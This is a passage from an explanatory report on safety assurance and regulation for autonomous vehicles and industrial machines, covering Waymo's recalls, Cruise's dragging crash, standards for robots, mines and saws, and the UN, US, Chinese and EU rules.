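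David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the results are evidence that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he added that the federal reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Companies don't have to report mileage, and a 2025 change to the reporting threshold makes it harder to compare new crash counts with old ones.

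Before it releases each version, Waymo claims in its safety case that its cars are safe enough. It later uses the crash record to check that claim, but does not treat the comparison as proof.

### School buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving past them.

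Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the problem to a software update. The software already had a feature to keep Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The update, which was released on 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road.

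Engineers look for this kind of fault with regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change. But both the old version and the new one would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus. To expose the fault, a test had to keep the lights flashing and the car waiting. It also had to run the feature and the new predictions together, because the fault came from the combination.

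Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then carried on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a case in Georgia. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a fix before the next scheduled release. The fix went out to the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

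Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for illegally passing school buses, though every car already had the software fix. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, but the Austin school district disagreed. The district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had announced its updates. It wanted the cars kept away from schools when children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

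A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. A Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

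The update could not have prevented this, because the car was right to stop and the human assistant was wrong. A safer design would keep the car still whenever its software detects flashing lights, whatever the assistant answers. The five human drivers suggest that a car can break this law and still be no worse than the traffic around it, which is a good reason not to use average human behaviour as the only standard.

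In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

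The fact that most of the violations came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. To take invented figures, if there were 20 violations in the 8 weeks before a fix and 30 in the 20 weeks after it, most would come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by 40%. Still, a fix for a known fault should reduce the rate by more than 40%, and NHTSA is right to ask what caused the later violations.

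None of this would have noticeably changed Waymo's crash statistics. If a Waymo car had injured one child beside a bus, injury crashes with pedestrians would have risen from 7 to 8, and the reduction would have fallen from 93% to 91%.

### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio, according to the trade publication TTNews, which gives the location. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes this as a defect in all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles, dating back to March 2022.

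The school-bus fault appeared within weeks of the update that caused it, but this one seems to have gone unrecognised for four years, until a car encountered water on a faster road. The software detected the water, but its response was wrong for such a road, and a test of the detector alone would not have revealed that.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing its cars' operational design domain (ODD). It tightened its weather rules and changed its maps to keep cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. Narrowing the ODD is much quicker than rewriting software and doesn't require validating new driving behaviour, but it works only if the company can predict where the water will be. Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May, when NHTSA told it to describe one in an amended report.

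Closed freeway lanes have been harder for Waymo's cars to handle. In April 2026 six of them drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet got information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covers 3,871 vehicles.

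Waymo had more freeway incidents in the autumn. Three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other cities as well. Before letting Waymo back, California wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

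Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued two more recalls at the end of November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns 11 cases since the start of October in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. None caused a collision, and the recall has no final fix yet. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already corrected by the time it filed the recall.

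Waymo's statistics for city streets may be correct and still be a poor guide to how its cars behave on freeways. City streets have closures too, but a road worker has far less time to get away when a car makes a mistake at 65 miles per hour.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA opened its own investigation five days later.

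Waymo said at the time that the car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour when it hit her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If that is right, the car's fast reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

But the comparison starts from the speed the car was already going when she appeared. The limit was 25 miles per hour, and a zone with a limit of 15 had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. It was half past eight in the morning beside a school, and a line of cars was dropping off children. A careful local driver might well have gone slower. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and hard braking, a car needs about 5.6 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour but only 2.3 metres from 10. Waymo's software therefore has to be judged on the speed it chose as well as how quickly it braked.

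This counts as one pedestrian injury in the crash statistics. Waymo's published categories don't separate children from adults, so they can't be used to check whether children benefit as much as everyone else.

### Cruise and what happens after a crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco until the October 2023 crash described earlier, in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The car stopped after hitting her, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull out of traffic, which is reasonable after a side impact, while the woman was under it.

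A human driver might have hit her too, but would very probably have stopped and looked before moving again. Developers who test only whether a car avoids a collision will miss this kind of failure. They also need tests that start at the moment of impact, with a person under the car, a damaged sensor or a wrong first classification.

Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash and played a video of it, but did not tell them about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, and that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors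 stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The early reports left out the dragging, so a researcher who relied on them would have recorded an ordinary pedestrian collision. Waymo's crash comparison and the IIHS study both rely on companies' reports about themselves. The penalties give companies a strong reason to be honest, but regulators have a better safeguard when they can demand the full video and sensor logs.

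### Faults in a whole fleet

Twelve of the 13 freeway incursions by Waymo cars in April and May happened on two days, 5 in Phoenix and 7 near San Francisco. Human mistakes would be more spread out, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next to reach it will probably misread it too.

The same uniformity makes correction easier. Nobody can retrain every driver in Austin to stop for school buses, but Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days. To benefit from this, a company has to notice the first case and act before the next car arrives. In May, seven cars entered the same kind of closure in one day, which suggests that Waymo could not do that then. An automatic rule that closed a road to the fleet after the first unexplained entry would cause little disruption, and a person could reopen the road if it was a false alarm.

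A company's own monitoring can also miss the same errors that its cars miss. In the January school-bus case, the assistant's answer might have made the manoeuvre look legitimate in Waymo's records. The bus had its own cameras, which film vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out. Records from equipment unconnected to the car are among the best checks available, but few construction sites have anything similar.

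Confirming a fix takes longer than installing it. If cars drove past 1 in every 200 stopped school buses before an update (a hypothetical figure), Waymo would need about 600 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the new rate was lower. Cars in service could collect those encounters, but this would put children at risk if the fix didn't work. Waymo can avoid much of that risk by replaying recorded encounters in simulation and staging others on a closed track. Until it has the results, it can also keep cars away from schools at the busiest times, as the Austin school district wanted.

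## How are autonomous machines assured in factories, warehouses and mines?

The Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at busy times. A factory or mine controls its site, so it can enforce such a rule on its own machines. It can also fence off an area, train everyone who enters, cap every vehicle's speed and repaint the floor if a robot keeps misreading it.

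Industry has disadvantages too. A large mining truck weighs about 500 tonnes when loaded. Layouts change, and new racking put up over a weekend can hide a doorway that people walk out of. Fleets are also small, so operating experience builds up slowly. A dozen warehouse trucks that each work 4,000 hours a year accumulate 48,000 hours. By the rule of three, a year without a dangerous failure shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 16,000 hours, and even SIL 1 requires a rate below 1 in 100,000.

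### Factories and warehouses

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for the company that makes the arm and another for the company that builds the work cell around it. The division makes sense because a fairly harmless arm becomes dangerous when it is fitted with a knife. The 2025 edition specifies more explicitly than the previous edition how dependable each safety function has to be. Machinery engineers usually grade dependability in performance levels (PL) from a to e instead of SILs. PL d allows 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2.

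Driverless forklifts and similar trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. It requires the truck to detect people in its path, generally at performance level d (PL d), and to stop before it hits them. Testers use a cylinder 70 millimetres across to represent a standing person's leg and one 200 millimetres across to represent a person lying down. The standard also requires whoever sets up the site to divide it into zones and leave room for a person to stand beside a passing truck. Where there is no room, the site needs lower speeds, warnings or barriers.

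A laser scanner is usually used for detection, because its maker can specify the smallest object it must detect and calculate a failure rate for the hardware. Nobody can yet do the same for a learned detector. DGUV Test, the testing and certification body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that the main functional safety standards for machinery contain no specific requirements for AI. Learned detectors also have far too high an error rate. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts typical misclassification rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures to reduce them.

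Learned perception therefore handles tasks in which a mistake causes delay. It finds the pallet, interprets the loading bay and decides whether to wait behind an obstacle or drive round it. If it mistakes a person for a pallet, the scanner still stops the truck.

This arrangement has drawbacks. A scanner that sweeps 15 centimetres above the floor detects both test cylinders, but its beam passes under a table top or another truck's raised forks. A camera with a learned model can spot those, which makes the truck safer in practice even though the model is not counted in the safety calculation. The scanner also stops the truck for anything it detects, whereas a human forklift driver can tell from a glance that a colleague intends to wait. Adler and Klaes argue that machines need this kind of situation-specific behaviour to perform well, but that it introduces many assumptions that engineers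 struggle to list, let alone check.

Some developers are already trying learned monitors on robots that work near people. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot cell in a working factory where a neural network detects obstacles in 3D sensor data. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the inner zone appears occupied, and slows to 70% of normal speed if only the outer zone does. The outer zone reaches 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, so a person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses it in less than 0.4 seconds. The developers rightly call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) reports that a camera system used to detect hands near a robot that works with a knife missed a hand three times in tests.

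### Mines

Mines rely more on keeping autonomous machines separate than on the machines' ability to perceive hazards. ISO 17757, whose second edition appeared in 2019, covers driverless and partly driverless machines in mining and earth-moving. It treats the trucks, radio network, positioning equipment, digital map and control room as one system, and calls for an autonomous operating zone with controlled access.

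In a typical open-pit mine, earth banks and a gate mark the edge of the autonomous zone. A vehicle with a driver may enter only if it carries equipment that reports its position, so that the control system can keep the trucks clear of it. People in the zone also carry a radio device that can stop the trucks. The trucks have obstacle sensors, but these are a second line of defence because such large trucks need a long distance to stop. Assuming a speed of 50 kilometres an hour, a one-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a truck needs about 62 metres, three times as far as the delivery van in the earlier sections.

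Separation fails when the map or the plan doesn't match what people are doing. In August 2014, an autonomous truck at an iron ore mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart with a driver aboard. The truck detected the cart and responded, but too late to avoid a collision. The state's mines regulator found that the driver hadn't known the truck's route, and that the mine had poorly managed changes to its road layout. In early 2019, driverless trucks collided with each other at two mines in the same state. Press reports linked one collision to a lost wireless connection and the other to a road wet from heavy rain. Failure to recognise an object doesn't seem to have been the main cause of any of the three collisions, so better perception tests would probably not have prevented them.

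Komatsu has sold driverless haulage systems since 2008 and has advertised that they have caused no injuries. The claim is plausible, but much of the benefit could come from having nobody in the cab and hardly anyone on the road, which would keep injuries low even if the trucks were poor at detecting people.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

For most machines, cutting the power is the safest response to trouble, but a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires its sensors, motors and balancing software to keep working.

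Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, built a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, and put a light curtain across the open side. The safety chain uses certified parts up to the stop command. In a conventional Siemens emergency-stop design, the equivalent chain ends in two switches that disconnect the power, and it has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, well within the limit for PL e. In the humanoid's cell, the robot's balancing software replaces the switches. No failure rate is available for that software, so there is none for the whole chain.

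The table shows how long each step takes.

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39, with a cut-off at 192 |
| Robot's computer handles the command | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 300–1,000 |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which includes the 39 milliseconds they observed for the wireless message. The total rises to nearly 1.3 seconds if the message instead takes 192 milliseconds, the longest delay the system allows before it treats the connection as lost. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2.0 metres in the longer. Both distances exceed the cell's shorter side, even before allowing for the robot walking towards the person.

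Stopping a walking robot faster isn't always safer, because too abrupt a halt can knock it over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues cut the wireless link 12 times, using four methods, and the robot ended up standing every time. The result is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence.

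The rules for emergency stops don't fit either. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop cuts it after the machine has stopped moving, and a category 2 stop leaves it on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1. But the robot needs power to stay standing, which seems closer to category 2, and the emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1.

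Until someone closes this gap, the dependable way to protect people is to keep them farther from the robot than it can travel, by walking and then falling, before it stops. Keeping that distance undermines much of the reason for buying a humanoid, which is that it can work in spaces designed for people.

Existing standards don't cover legged and other self-balancing robots in industry. According to BSI, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industry. A separate draft for other industrial mobile robots, listed by ISS, also excludes them. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover their use in workplaces closed to the public. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change a great deal. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable,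 according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group. That timetable points to publication in mid-2028 at the earliest. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, will follow separately.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on safety. It also describes a government programme to deploy the robots sooner, which aims for regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy on the scale of 10,000 units.

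### Hand detection at a circular saw

A dimension saw is a large table saw with a sliding table, and its operator works with both hands close to the blade. A guard covers the blade, but operators often don't adjust it properly. IFA (2024), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, cites 177 accidents on table saws in trade and industry between 2014 and 2017.

The Altendorf Group, a German saw maker, sells a saw that uses cameras and a machine-learning component to detect hands. When it detects one in the danger zone, the blade drops below the table within a fraction of a second. Furniture Production, a trade magazine, lists the conditions for certification as a hand speed of up to 2 metres per second, performance level c (PL c) and "appropriate" reliability in detecting hands. The last condition is less precise than the other two. If detection and lowering took a quarter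 of a second together, a hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel half a metre, so the cameras have to cover an area well beyond the blade.

PL c allows at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the cameras were the only protection and a hand came dangerously close once an hour (an invented figure). The system could then miss at most 3 hands in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need a million approaches without a miss. A test rig making one approach every ten seconds could do that in about four months, but with the same few dummy hands, so the results would be little evidence of how well the system detects a real hand in an unfamiliar glove. A model at the better end of Adler and Klaes's range, wrong once in 1,000 times, would miss more than 300 times as many hands as the limit allows if each error meant a missed hand. The saw may do far better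 than that, since its cameras get several chances to see each hand.

The system passed IFA's tests with different skin colours, tattoos, dirt, lighting and hand positions. At start-up, the saw must recognise both of the operator's hands before the blade will turn. Altendorf Group's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* quotes an independent institute as finding that the camera system prevented damage to the test specimens in every test.

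IFA nevertheless classified it as an assistance system, not a protective device. To qualify as a protective device, it would have to be proven to recognise all hands in every work situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for machine learning. The blade guard is therefore still required.

This is a sensible compromise. As a backup to the guard, the system acts only when something has already gone wrong, and even if it missed 1 hand in 100, it would prevent 99% of the injuries that would otherwise follow. Operators could start to trust it and leave the guard up, but at that miss rate, a hundred times as many hands would have to reach the blade to cancel the benefit.

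The draft of the saw standard's next edition, ISO (2026), takes the same approach. It calls such equipment an active injury mitigation system and requires PL c for the interlocks around the system, such as the one that stops it from triggering while someone changes the blade. It sets no performance level for hand detection and no minimum detection rate, although its guidance suggests measuring that rate. The handbook must state that the system doesn't replace other safety devices and that users should not rely on it unconditionally. Voting on the draft had closed by 28 April 2026, according to *ISO/DIS 19085-5*, an entry from DPS, Albania's standards body.

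### Zeller's toy vehicle

Engineers who combine a learned detector with conventional parts need to know which combinations of problems can hurt someone. Zeller (2023), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, tried a method for identifying these combinations at Siemens on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle. The vehicle measures distance with ultrasound, detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, and combines the results to control braking. The analysis covers two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop.

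Zeller's method extends the fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures that could cause it. Besides failures, Zeller includes deficiencies, each of which combines a weakness in a working part with the condition that exposes it, as in SOTIF. In a simplified version, the rover fails to detect someone if the ultrasonic sensor breaks or a soft coat absorbs its pulses, and at the same time the camera breaks or the network misses a dark figure. That gives four pairs of causes. Engineers check each pair for a safeguard and look for single causes that could cause the hazard on their own, such as failed brakes. They can still overlook a shared cause, such as a thick black coat that absorbs the sound and hides its wearer from the camera.

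Zeller reports that the method showed where safeguards were missing. Experts could work on separate components and then join their trees, and linking the trees to the design model kept them consistent with it. Serious problems remain. The method could not assign a probability to a deficiency, so the tree could show how a collision might happen but not how often. Identifying hazards was also very hard for machines in open surroundings, where each situation can bring different hazards.

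The case shows that the method is workable, not that a machine is safe, and a toy rover is very different from a 500-tonne truck. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes Zeller's later work on a harder case, a driverless regional train. Published examples for industrial machinery are still scarce. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) found no detailed safety case for AI in machinery, and they note that machine builders rarely write safety cases at all.

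### Too few records to count

Public data on autonomous machines in industry are much poorer than those on driverless taxis.

| | Driverless taxis in the US | Autonomous industrial machines |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Companies must report crashes to NHTSA | Employers report serious injuries under general workplace rules |
| Was the machine driving itself? | Stated in the report | Often unclear from accident statistics |
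| Amount of use | Waymo publishes its mileage | No common public record of operating hours |
| Human comparison | Crash and mileage data for the same counties | Injury rates for an industry or type of machine |
| Incidents without injury | Many are public, through crash reports and recalls | Mostly stay within the company |

As with Zoox's crashes, we can't tell whether 177 saw accidents is a lot without knowing how much the saws were used. US mining data are somewhat better because mines report hours worked as well as injuries, but those hours are for people rather than driverless trucks.

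Small fleets make this worse. Suppose a mine's 30 driverless trucks each run 6,000 hours a year, and trucks with drivers injure someone once every 500,000 hours (invented figures). The mine would need 1.5 million hours without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its driverless trucks injure people no more often. That would take more than eight years, during which the software would change many times. Several mines could reach that total in one or two years by pooling their records, provided they counted injuries and hours the same way.

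For now, a manufacturer can support the claim that its truck's scanner and brakes meet PL d, but a record of no injuries is not enough to support the claim that its trucks are safer than human drivers. Wolny and colleagues suggest that a company start with a few closely supervised machines and add more, with less supervision, as field data confirm the assumptions in its safety case.

The saw may be the easiest machine on which to find out whether hand detection prevents accidents. If 40,000 table saws were in use in Germany (an invented figure), 177 accidents in four years would be about 1.1 a year for every 1,000 saws. If hand detection made no difference, 5,000 saws fitted with it would average five or six accidents a year, and the chance of a year with none would be only 0.4%. Firms that buy the system may be more careful than others, so insurers would have to compare them with similar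 firms. The insurers already record the accidents, and would mainly need to add whether the saw had the system and whether the guard was down.

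## Who checks the evidence, and what does the law require?

The law determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine the evidence, and whether that happens before or after the machine reaches the public. IFA tested the saw's hand detection and classified it as an assistance system, so the saw still needs its blade guard. By contrast, no federal authority had to approve the update that led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

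### Three ways to check

Under the strictest model, a manufacturer can't sell a product until a public authority has examined and approved it. European countries and Japan approve new types of car this way, and the FAA does the same for aircraft.

Under the second model, an independent organisation examines the evidence. In EU law, this is a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess certain products before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

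Under the third model, self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and starts selling it. If the regulator later finds a defect, it can demand a recall. Cars in the US and most machines in the EU reach the market this way.

| | Approval before sale | Independent body | Self-certification with recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A public authority | A notified body | The manufacturer |
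| When outsiders usually examine the evidence | Before sale | Before sale | After a complaint, an accident or a spot check |
| Main weakness | It takes time, and officials may lack the expertise | The manufacturer chooses and pays its own assessor | People may be hurt before anyone checks |

The delay matters more for software than for brakes, because developers update software so often. Suppose a faulty update causes two dangerous incidents a week and the company takes ten weeks to notice and fix it, for a total of 20 incidents (the figures are invented). If an authority reviews every update for four weeks, it may stop the faulty one. But if it misses the fault, the fix also has to wait four weeks, and the total rises to 28. The review therefore reduces the expected number of incidents only if the authority catches more than about 29% of such faults. Letting urgent fixes go out before review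 would avoid most of the eight extra incidents.

### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). Their technical requirements match, but they belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement between countries that mostly approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, which relies on self-certification.

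Both require the manufacturer to have a safety management system covering the whole life of the ADS, and auditors must check it, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The system consists of the company's procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and responding to problems on the road. For the delivery van in the earlier sections, an auditor might ask who can take the fleet off the road after one van drives into a closed lane, and how long that takes.

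The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. If authorities are not convinced, they can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

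Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Regulators are still working out what to measure. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of possible warning signs against records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The best sign was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is useful for spotting trends, but most individual alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

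The rules set no numerical threshold for safety, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum detection rate. The vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the draft quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

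A competent and careful driver is a tougher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparison. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin along with the Waymo, but a careful driver would have stopped. The standard is also harder to apply, because nobody has crash rates for careful drivers alone. Manufacturers will have to argue from particular situations, such as what a careful driver would do beside a school at 8:30 a.m.

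It makes sense to avoid relying on fixed tests because they can easily miss a problem, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed, and because developers can tune a system to a published test without making it safer elsewhere. But without pass marks, two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. The drafting group tried to reduce that risk with a guidance document in November 2026 on the evidence manufacturers should supply and the structure of the safety case. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology".

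### What the UN votes bind countries to do

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the countries in the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of those countries object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at once. It won't apply in countries that object or opt out.

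Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for GTR 26 on 24 June, and three countries abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote put the GTR on a global register but did not make it law anywhere. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start the process of adding some or all of it to national law. A party that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

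### Japan's proposal on end-to-end driving

The drafting group will continue for another three years. In October 2026 Japan asked it to consider end-to-end driving models. Japan sees advantages in them, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for expensive maps. But it is concerned that outsiders can't easily see why such a model made a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

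Japan proposes that the group identify the problems, discuss whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules. This is a plan for discussion, so manufacturers can't yet tell what extra evidence they might need. The existing safety case requirements still apply to an end-to-end van, but more of the evidence has to come from how the whole van behaves.

The United Kingdom has raised another gap and wants agreed definitions for the different kinds of remote help, followed perhaps by requirements for what a vehicle does when that help doesn't arrive. This matters because help can be delayed, as it was when requests from Waymo's cars backed up during San Francisco's power cut.

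### The United States relies on the manufacturer's word

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and none specifies how well an ADS must drive. A company can therefore fit an ADS to an ordinary car that meets the standards and deploy it without federal approval. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits.

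NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and companies will not have to follow the new version either. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that runs for a year and may be extended, and it plans to publish draft chapters one at a time. The proposed topics include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. The list is well chosen, because Waymo and Cruise have had well-known failures in the last three areas.

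Cars without a steering wheel or pedals can have difficulty meeting standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year from these standards, and Zoox obtained such an exemption for its robotaxi in July 2026. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, including extra reporting. A company that removes the steering wheel can therefore face more federal scrutiny before deployment than one that keeps it, even if their software is equally good.

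Federal officials are also investigating Tesla's Cybercab, another robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Under self-certification, an investigation may be the first time officials closely examine a manufacturer's claims, and opening one does not mean they have found the car unsafe.

The House of Representatives passed a bill setting national rules for autonomous vehicles in 2017, but the Senate did not. A more recent House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require developers to have a safety case and would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year. Requiring a safety case would be an improvement because investigators could compare a company's claims with what happened, but it would prevent few accidents unless someone independent read the safety case before the cars were on the road.

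### China adds detail

China is taking a more prescriptive approach. Its delegate told a UN working group in January 2026 that the corresponding national rules build on the draft GTR but contain additional and more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system. These rules are a mandatory standard.

Detailed requirements leave less to the judgement of individual assessors and make it easier to treat manufacturers alike. They also go out of date sooner. For example, a rule written for separate perception and planning software may make little sense for an end-to-end model. China also voted for GTR 26, so its manufacturers may be able to use much of the same evidence at home and abroad.

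### The EU's new rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers industrial robots, warehouse trucks, presses and saws, but not motor vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025) by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for some riskier kinds they can do so only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards the EU accepts as a way to meet the law.

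A notified body must always assess six categories of machinery product. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and the guards on drive shafts. The other two, set out in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine.

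The regulation allows compulsory assessment when a category poses a serious risk and, for example, suitable standards are lacking or the methods for assessing that risk are uncertain. Learned safety functions fit both of these examples well. In April 2026, participants in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) raised concerns that existing standards only partly cover the regulation's AI requirements.

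When the learned system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This keeps the work manageable, but it could miss problems in how the parts work together. If a camera replaced the guard on the power press from the first section, a notified body might confirm that the camera detects hands within 0.1 seconds, while a worn brake stops the dies too slowly to keep a hand from reaching them. The press maker remains responsible for showing that the camera and brake together stop the dies in time, and in many cases no outsider has to check this.

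### Does a frozen model evolve?

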